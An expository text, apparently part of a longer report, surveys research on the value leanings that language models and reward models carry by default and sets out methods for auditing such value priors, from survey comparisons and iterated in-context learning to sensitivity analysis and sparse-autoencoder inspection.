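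Neither result shows that people share the values equally. A model can be a better starting point than a blank learner for everyone and still be much better for some people than for others.

### Whose opinions models match

Researchers have compared language models' answers with international opinion surveys since at least 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists several early studies, including one by Anthropic that used more than 2,500 survey questions. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of five GPT models found that their answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In later versions, naming a country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to those of people there for 71% to 81% of countries, but didn't remove the Western default.

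The most detailed recent evidence comes from Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of possible answers}}$$

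The models were closer to people who were richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. The table shows some of the gaps, averaged over the ten models. The last column converts each gap into steps on a question with ten possible answers.

| Closer group | More distant group | Gap in score | Steps out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.9 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.5 |
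| Most comfortable on their income | Least comfortable | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to have the same mix of education, income and other characteristics.

The overall scores, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, are harder to interpret. If people's answers to a five-point question are spread evenly, a model scores 0.76 by always picking the midpoint and 0.60 by always picking an extreme. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to pick midpoints, so their high scores may reflect caution more than shared values. The comparison also leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them on controversial topics.

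Studies with more countries find a similar pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came closest to opinion in countries such as the United States and Chile. It was much further from opinion in Egypt and Myanmar, and wasn't especially close to Chinese opinion. For most countries, the average of all countries' answers was a better match than DeepSeek-R1's answers. Asking in the local language usually improved the match, and the average match with China rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

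Surveys measure stated opinions rather than the advice most users want. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was more group-minded than the survey answers.

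The direction of the gap fits the other studies, but its size means little because Jeripity Venkata compared advice about arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce. These are different measures, even though both were put on a scale from 1 to 5. The two raters also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts survey respondents into five types and finds that the models resemble a minority who care unusually strongly about power and independence.

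### From newspapers to chatbot answers

These studies tested finished assistants, so they can't show whether a leaning came from pretraining or from later feedback. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one influence from its source. In an open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language part and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% were on known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of them in the training text.

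The researchers then continued pretraining an open model, Llama 2 13B, on different kinds of Chinese text and gave it ordinary English-language training afterwards. When the added text was 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

The evidence about commercial models is less direct. They reproduced some phrases typical of state media. Across 37 countries, they also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but this pattern could have other causes.

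Officials had stated and approved the views in those articles for newspaper readers, but nobody had approved them as a prior for chatbot users. A developer who collected the text automatically may not have known it contained those views.

### Are these values stable enough to measure?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that surveys of this kind reveal stable values. They gave five models the same questions but reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

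They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on the country. The model favoured some countries when it had to choose, but picked "no preference" every time that was an option.

This is a serious problem for the European study. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, which reduces chance variation, but they always kept the survey's original scale and order. Similar results from ten models don't fully answer the objection, because all ten saw the same format. The studies of political figures and personal advice provide better support because they didn't rely on survey questions. Together, they make the general direction of the findings more believable than any particular number.

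Khan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and accept that surveys may work in narrower settings. Their results also aren't reassuring for users, because a product's users get whatever leaning the model shows in the format the product uses, even if that leaning would disappear in another format.

### Predicting a preference and deciding whether it counts

Acting on a prior means deciding whose wishes should count, and a good prediction of what people want doesn't settle that.

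Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, show that a model can predict a country's opinions better than it reflects them when answering a user from that country. They asked four models 101 survey questions in several ways. When GPT-5.4 had to predict how someone from a given country would answer, it moved 0.073 closer to that country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt said only that the user came from that country, it moved 0.007 closer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.019 and 0.018.

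It isn't obvious that a model should reflect local opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this. In the advice study, the largest gap between the models and local opinion concerned women's careers after marriage. A developer could close this gap by having the model advise women in conservative countries to put their families first. The advice would match the national average, but a woman may ask because she disagrees with her neighbours, and even if she doesn't, it is unclear why their views should decide her career.

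*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that designers shouldn't treat all stated preferences as equally valid. They could, for example, require each value to be connected to real human situations and practices. That might give a designer grounds to discount a taste for flattery, but somebody would still have to choose the requirement. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that talk of universal "human values" hides such choices because it doesn't specify which values the developers mean.

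### The minority does the correcting

Even an accurate prior treats people unequally. Suppose 90% of owners want books stored with books, 10% want them within reach, and the robot starts with exactly those probabilities. An owner in the majority gets the right behaviour without answering a single question. For an owner in the minority, the odds start at 9 to 1 against. With answers that are right 80% of the time, the logarithm of the odds again falls by about 0.83 per answer, so reaching even odds takes

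$$\frac{\ln 9}{0.83} \approx 2.6$$

or about three answers.

The table shows the chance that the robot favours the right reward after a given number of answers. In the last column, the robot started with equal probabilities.

| Answers | Majority owner | Minority owner | Any owner, equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 94% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 91% | 98% |

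After three answers, the prior raises the average success rate from 90% to 94% but lowers the minority's from 90% to 51%. A company that looked only at the average would see an improvement.

Wightman and colleagues found that people's distance from the models is correlated with income, education and religion. People in the more distant groups may therefore have to correct a model more often, although the average gaps are modest. If preferences were independent, this burden would be widely shared. With ten such preferences, each held by 90% of people, 65% of owners would be in the minority on at least one.

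### What people have been asked to approve

The simplest step towards approval is to publish the intended values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models, and the company uses the document in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar document, published so that the public can criticise it and help improve it. Publication makes explicit only the values that the writers have thought of, so it can't disclose a leaning that nobody has noticed.

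Publishing a set of values also doesn't mean that people have approved them. California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Claude's constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that such a thorough document can make open questions look settled. A Lawfare article raises the question of whether outside reviewers will have any real authority to change the constitution.

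Some developers have asked the public what values their models should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports on a model trained to follow principles based on public input. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and maths. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't.

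These exercises give people some influence, but OpenAI still decided which changes to adopt. General agreement is also weak evidence of what small groups value, because a representative survey of 1,000 people includes only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

Preference datasets such as PRISM cover more countries, but they record people's judgments of particular responses rather than their approval of a general policy. For example, someone may prefer a warm reply to a cold one without agreeing that a chatbot should flatter everybody.

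Most of this input reaches a model only after pretraining. Feedback can then weaken a value the model has already absorbed but may not remove it. Developers have started to intervene earlier, in a stage called midtraining, between pretraining and the final training on feedback. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work on using model specifications at this stage, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the idea to values about animals.

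Midtraining could bring publicly approved values closer to the prior, but it could also let a small team add values that the public has never discussed. It adds to what a model learned from its original text rather than replacing it. None of these exercises asked anyone to approve that text, which is far too long for a public panel to read.

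## How to audit a value prior

An audit of a value prior aims to find the values a system acts on when its user has said little or nothing, and to measure how much feedback it takes to change them. An auditor can test what a finished system prefers without reading the text it learned from. The table divides the audit into six steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
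| List the assumptions | Design documents, code, feedback data, base model | Each assumption, with who stated and approved it | Documents don't mention what their authors left out |
| Read out preferences before any feedback | The untouched system and a set of test choices | The choices it predicts or makes | The results depend on which questions the auditor asks |
| Change one prior | Two versions of the system and the same feedback | The decisions that flip | Both versions may share the assumption that matters |
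| Remove the personal part | A personalised system and answers it hasn't seen | The change in accuracy | No change may mean that the method couldn't detect personal tastes |
| Plant a known value | Altered feedback or an altered model | Whether the other tests find the value | Planted values are often stronger than real ones |
| Compare groups | New answers from each group | Error rates after zero, five and ten answers | Small groups give noisy rates |

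### Listing the assumptions

The list of assumptions starts with the hypothesis space, the probabilities over it, the choice model, anything learned from other tasks or people, and the pretrained weights. For each entry, the auditor notes whether it changes behaviour, who stated it and who approved it. The auditor also has to ask owners how they decide where things go, because reading the robot's feature list won't reveal that visibility is missing.

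The feedback data belong on the list too. If the responses that people compare never differ in some respect, their choices can't show what they want in that respect, and the learned reward depends on the prior there. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes in words what a dataset can and can't measure. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a long list of numbers from a few active features. Here the numbers represent the difference between two responses, and about four of 32 features are active for each pair. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", from five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

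One audit covered seven datasets. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to talk to chatbots about values, but the responses in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question. Those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment. Preferences also conflicted across datasets. Annotators of one safety dataset preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while on the public site LMArena a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A developer who mixes these two datasets gives the reward model contradictory feedback.

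The features provided about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so the descriptions miss much of what the reward model can predict. They also show only which features tend to accompany preferred responses, not why people preferred them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim but turns comparisons into written principles that a reader can check for bias.

### Reading out preferences before any feedback

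Statisticians call this step a prior predictive check. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate the data those parameters would produce, and ask whether the results look plausible. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) justifies this approach on the grounds that experts find it much easier to judge simulated data than distributions over a complex model's parameters. According to *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017), simulated data also reflect how the prior and the likelihood work together. In reward learning, the auditor therefore checks the choice model at the same time.

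The robot that started with probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20% on its three rewards predicts a 38% chance that a new owner would rather have the novel on the sofa than on the shelf. A designer who doesn't know whether 70% is the right probability for "store like with like" can still ask a few owners whether they would put a half-read novel back on the shelf.

The check can also show that a prior meant to be vague is extreme. Suppose a designer doesn't want to favour either of two options, so they give the difference between the options' rewards a Gaussian prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the same option at least 95% of the time if the difference is more than 3 in either direction. This prior implies that 76% of people are that consistent. With a standard deviation of 1, the share would be 0.3%.

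*PriorWeaver* (2025) makes the check iterative for analysts who have no data yet. The tool draws ten sets of parameters from the prior and shows the predictions beside a chart of what the analyst expects. If some predicted incomes are negative, for example, the analyst can revise the prior and try again. But an analyst who keeps revising until the predictions match the chart has fitted the prior to their own expectations, which may be wrong.

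An auditor can ask a language model questions that contain no evidence for any answer, so that any preference comes from the model. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted the alphabet. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, but every model favoured some over others. One version of Gemma 3 strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher shifts letters by three places.

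Cheng and colleagues then used questions about social groups that don't give enough information to answer. Each question has an answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown", which is correct. The usual bias score combines two faults, guessing and favouring the stereotype when guessing. Suppose one model gives the three answers probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, and another gives them 20%, 0% and 80% (invented numbers). Both lean towards the stereotype by 20 points, but the first almost always guesses and the second usually answers "unknown". Cheng and colleagues found a contrast of this kind within a single model. Its scores for disability and religion were similar, but it rarely answered "unknown" about disability and mostly did about religion.

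Because the prompts contain no evidence, the calculation amounts to averaging the model's log-odds over all the questions and moving the result slightly towards equal probabilities. The intervals around the averages were narrow, but a model can have a precise average and still lean one way on half the questions and the other way on the rest.

### Iterated in-context learning

Some priors are hard to read out directly, because every sensible question contains some evidence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use with people. To find a model's prior over how long men live, the auditor does the following:

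1. Tell the model a man's age, say 40, and ask how old he will be when he dies.
2. If it answers 78, draw a new age at random between 1 and 78.
3. Ask about a man of that age in a fresh prompt, and keep repeating these steps.

Only one number passes from each round to the next, so the influence of the starting age fades. If the model's answers are draws from a Bayesian posterior, the predictions settle into its prior. To see why, suppose a prediction $h$ already follows the prior $p(h)$. The new age $d$ comes from $p(d \mid h)$ and the next prediction $h'$ from $p(h' \mid d)$, so the probability of $h'$ is

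$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d) \sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h')$$

The next prediction follows the prior too, and so do all later ones.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each of several quantities. To check the results, they tested whether the priors predicted GPT-4's answers to related questions. For questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off, the elicited prior did better than a uniform one on three of four measures, though mostly by small margins.

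*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applies the method to something closer to a value. In the Trust Game, one player sends part of $10 to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers showed 20 models five such exchanges, asked what share the next player would return, and simulated five new exchanges from the answer. People return 37% on average. GPT-4.1's prior was the closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. When GPT-4.1 itself played the second player, its elicited prior predicted its choices slightly better than the human distribution did (a typical error of 0.119 compared with 0.127). However, the models were asked what people will do, so an auditor can't infer from their answers how generous they would advise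 people to be.

The method can also produce a prior that the model doesn't have. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, consider a model that uses no prior: given 7 heads in 10 tosses, it predicts 70 in 100. As the chain goes on, chance moves the proportion up and down until one batch comes up all heads or all tails, after which it can't change. Chains that start from 3 heads in 10 finish at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70%. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model has a prior that every coin is completely biased. Zhu and Griffiths had found a similar two-peaked pattern for GPT-4 and noted that it matched results from people.

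Cui and Yu recommend repeating the procedure from different starting values, because a real prior should give the same result each time. On coins, GPT-4o mini failed this test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed with a prior centred on fair coins. GPT-4o also gave the same result from every start, but it was nearly always all heads, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu don't interpret this as a belief about coins, so a model can pass the test with a misleading result. Yan and colleagues started their chains from nine values, and all 20 models converged, which makes a false prior less likely in their results.

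### Changing one prior at a time

Once the auditor knows what a system prefers at the start, they can use sensitivity analysis to see how much those preferences matter after feedback. The auditor changes one assumption, keeps the feedback the same and records which decisions change.

Suppose rewards A and B predict opposite answers to every question, and each answer matches the true reward 80% of the time. The owner gives three answers for B and two for A. Two from each side cancel, and the remaining answer for B multiplies its odds by 4. A learner that began at even odds now assigns B a probability of 80%. For a learner that began at 90% for A, the odds on B rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9. That is a probability of only 31%, so the two learners act differently after the same five answers.

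With 25 answers split 15 to 10, the odds on B grow by a factor of $4^5$, or 1,024. Both learners now assign B a probability above 99%, so their starting probabilities hardly matter.

But an owner who answers correctly 80% of the time should favor the true reward in about 20 of 25 answers, and would favor it in 15 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A split of 15 to 10 looks more like 60% accuracy, at which each answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The table shows the probability of B at 80% and 60% accuracy.

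| Assumed accuracy | Answers for B and A | Began at 90% for A | Began at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 and 2 | 31% | 80% |
| 80% | 15 and 10 | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 3 and 2 | 14% | 60% |
| 60% | 15 and 10 | 46% | 88% |

At 60% accuracy, the two learners still disagree after 25 answers. An auditor who varied only the starting probabilities would have reported that the feedback had resolved their disagreement. The choice model is also a prior, so an audit needs to vary it too.

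Robust Bayesian analysis extends this from two priors to a whole class of them and computes the lowest and highest posterior that any prior in the class gives. If the class includes all prior probabilities for B from 10% to 50%, five answers at 80% accuracy give B a posterior between 31% and 80%. The auditor can also report the tipping point, which here is a prior of 20%. Anyone who started above that ends up favoring B, so people who disagree about the prior can see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

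With more than two candidates, a common choice is to keep most of the original prior $P_0$ and let the rest go anywhere:

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_0 + \varepsilon\,Q$$

where $Q$ can be any distribution over the candidates. Take the robot that started at 10%, 70% and 20%, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. After the owner picks the sofa, the probability of "store like with like" can be anywhere from 32% to 58%, and that of "keep things within reach" from 18% to 52%. If the whole movable fifth goes to "keep things within reach", that candidate leads by 52% to 32%, so the robot's original conclusion isn't robust. Even this class has a gap, since every prior in it gives zero probability to an owner who wants things in view.

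An auditor can also swap parts of a prior to find which part causes a problem. Arcanjo and colleagues kept the centres of their language model's prior but replaced its widths with those of a prior fitted to survey data. Accuracy before the learner saw any choices changed by at most 2 points, so the survey prior's higher starting accuracy came from its centres. But the learner then improved faster on six of the seven datasets, which suggests that the original widths had slowed it.

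The equivalent test for a reward model is to train different base models on the same comparisons, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma. This reveals only differences between the base models, so it would miss a value that both absorbed from similar web text.

### Removing the personal part and planting a known value

When Eldagla and colleagues set everyone's personal terms to zero, accuracy on real users hardly changed. That result applies to responses represented as embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Movva and colleagues applied personal weights to a selection of described features instead, and report that the weights improved predictions on one of the same datasets, Community Alignment, after a few examples per person. An auditor who finds that the personal terms don't improve accuracy should therefore try another representation before telling a developer to drop them.

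An auditor can check whether a test works by planting a known value and seeing if the test finds it. Cheng and colleagues first ran their method on artificial data with a known prior, and Christian and colleagues checked theirs on a copy of Gemma they had trained to answer with words about authority. Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference for fluent writing in real comparisons and refitted the shared reward. The direction they recovered had a cosine of at least 0.98 with the planted one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

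They also ran the opposite test, flipping each person's choices at random. Accuracy fell to chance, and none of the tested concepts showed up in the fitted reward. If a test still finds a value in data scrambled this way, the value comes from the test itself.

Strong planted values are easy to find, so an auditor should plant the same value at several strengths and report the lowest strength that the tests detect. Detecting a mild leaning takes many test pairs. An auditor needs about 780 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a system favours one side 55% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting a 60% lean takes about 190.

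### Errors after zero, five and ten answers

In the earlier example, 90% of owners want books stored with books, and a good average hid the owners for whom the prior was wrong. The table shows how often the robot in that example favours the wrong reward, again assuming that answers are right 80% of the time.

| Owners | No answers | Five answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
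| Minority | 100% | 26% | 3% |
| All | 10% | 3% | 0.9% |

An auditor who tests only after ten answers will find almost nothing wrong, but many owners will give up before then. Eldagla and colleagues tested new users at several points, starting with five answers, but reported only averages, which don't show whether adapting helped some people while making predictions worse for others.

The auditor also has to decide which groups to compare. Age, gender and income were poor predictors of most choices in *Agentic-Priors*, so the people a prior serves badly may be spread across every demographic group. The auditor would find them by grouping people according to what they turned out to prefer. Small groups are a problem with either method, because an error rate estimated from 40 answers can be as much as 15 percentage points too high or too low.

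### Looking inside a reward model

The tests so far treat the system as a black box. With access to a reward model's internal activity, an auditor can also look for the features it rewards. A sparse autoencoder approximates the hidden representation $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_j$, with most of the strengths $f_j$ equal to zero:

$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

If the reward is $u \cdot h$, each active feature adds about $f_j\,(u \cdot d_j)$ to the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so that a reader can trace each score to a small number of features.

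*SAFER* (2025) looks for safety features in an existing reward model. It compares feature strengths between the responses people chose and those they rejected, keeps the features with large differences, and asks GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of responses that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores new responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse features to detect when a reward model is relying on something unstable.

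An auditor who compares only the strongest features of two reward models can underestimate how similarly the models behave. Eldagla and colleagues listed the 50 strongest of 16,384 features for their shared reward and for the pretrained one. The lists had one feature in common on PRISM and two on Community Alignment. Yet the two rewards ranked responses fairly similarly, with score correlations of 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment.

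### Concept directions depend on who wrote the texts

An auditor can use a concept direction to check whether the reward favours a named quality. A language model writes pairs of responses, one with a lot of the quality and one with little. The concept direction is the average difference between their embeddings, and its cosine with the reward direction indicates how strongly the reward favours the quality.

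Eldagla and colleagues found that these directions depend heavily on which language model wrote the texts. They had tested their shared reward on Community Alignment against eleven concepts. Seven alignments were larger than chance would explain, but all of them were below 0.08 in size. They then gave two language models identical prompts to generate the texts for six of the concepts.

| Concept | Alignment with the shared reward | Cosine between the two writers' directions |
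|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Repetition | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Creativity | −0.02 | 0.95 |

For confidence, the two writers' directions are 41 degrees apart, while an alignment of 0.08 puts the reward only about 4 degrees from being unrelated to the concept. Changing the writer therefore shifts the direction by far more than the effect the researchers were measuring. For repetition, the cosine between the two directions is slightly negative, so even the sign of the alignment may change with the writer, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Random variation doesn't explain this, because directions from two halves of the same writer's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99.

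The method may still be useful for larger effects. The alignments kept the same order with the second writer's texts, although diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. The pretrained reward's alignments were much larger, up to 0.49 for helpfulness. The researchers recommend naming the model that wrote the texts or averaging over several writers.

The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so an auditor who reports on both has effectively tested one thing. When the researchers fitted the shared reward separately on two halves of the users, the two rewards had a cosine of only 0.37, even though their scores had a correlation of 0.92. Rewards that give very similar scores can therefore point in quite different directions, and a small alignment with a concept may not appear in a different sample of users.

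### Asking people to check the description

People can judge a description of their preferences more easily than a list of weights. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option, grouped the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, and found a direction for each dimension in the embeddings. They tested the method with about 900 people, half judging moral dilemmas and half choosing films. In some versions, the system responded to each choice with three statements about what the person seemed to like, and the person could correct them.

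The named dimensions predicted choices 7 to 8 points better than the same number of random directions. They also did at least as well as the directions that capture the most variation between options, so making the model readable didn't reduce its accuracy.

The corrections were less reliable. When people could only keep or delete each statement, their edits improved predictions by 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films. Yet people choosing films clearly preferred the summary based on their edits and rated its predictions as more accurate. A user who approves a description has given some consent to it, but an auditor still needs to test it against the user's choices.

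The dimensions may also contain the biases of the language model that named them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't check the dimensions against any independent list. For chatbot responses, the fifteen dimensions covered only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, so a user who reads and approves all fifteen has seen only a small part of what a reward model could respond to.

### What no audit can settle

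An auditor finds only the values they test for. Exhaustive token search covers every one-word answer, but only to questions that somebody chose. Automated descriptions reduce the need to guess which values to test for, though they depend on the data and the language model that writes them.

Finding a value also doesn't show whether it is right. Zhu and Griffiths elicited GPT-4's expectations about how long Pharaohs reigned and found them more realistic than people's, because people apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. That comparison was possible because records of the reigns exist, but there is no similar record of how much a user's independence should count against their family's wishes. An auditor can report that a model favours independence, how strongly, and how many answers it takes to reverse that preference, but somebody with the authority to decide still has to judge whether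 the preference is acceptable.

Most of the tests described here come from university researchers, who worked with open models or through public interfaces. Developers could do more, since they can retrain their own models with one part of the training changed and compare errors across real users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on how their models should behave can serve as a checklist for an audit, but they describe intended behavior, not test results. An audit published by a developer should include the questions asked and the weakest planted value that the tests could detect. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a report of no bias means the model has none or the tests were too weak to find it.
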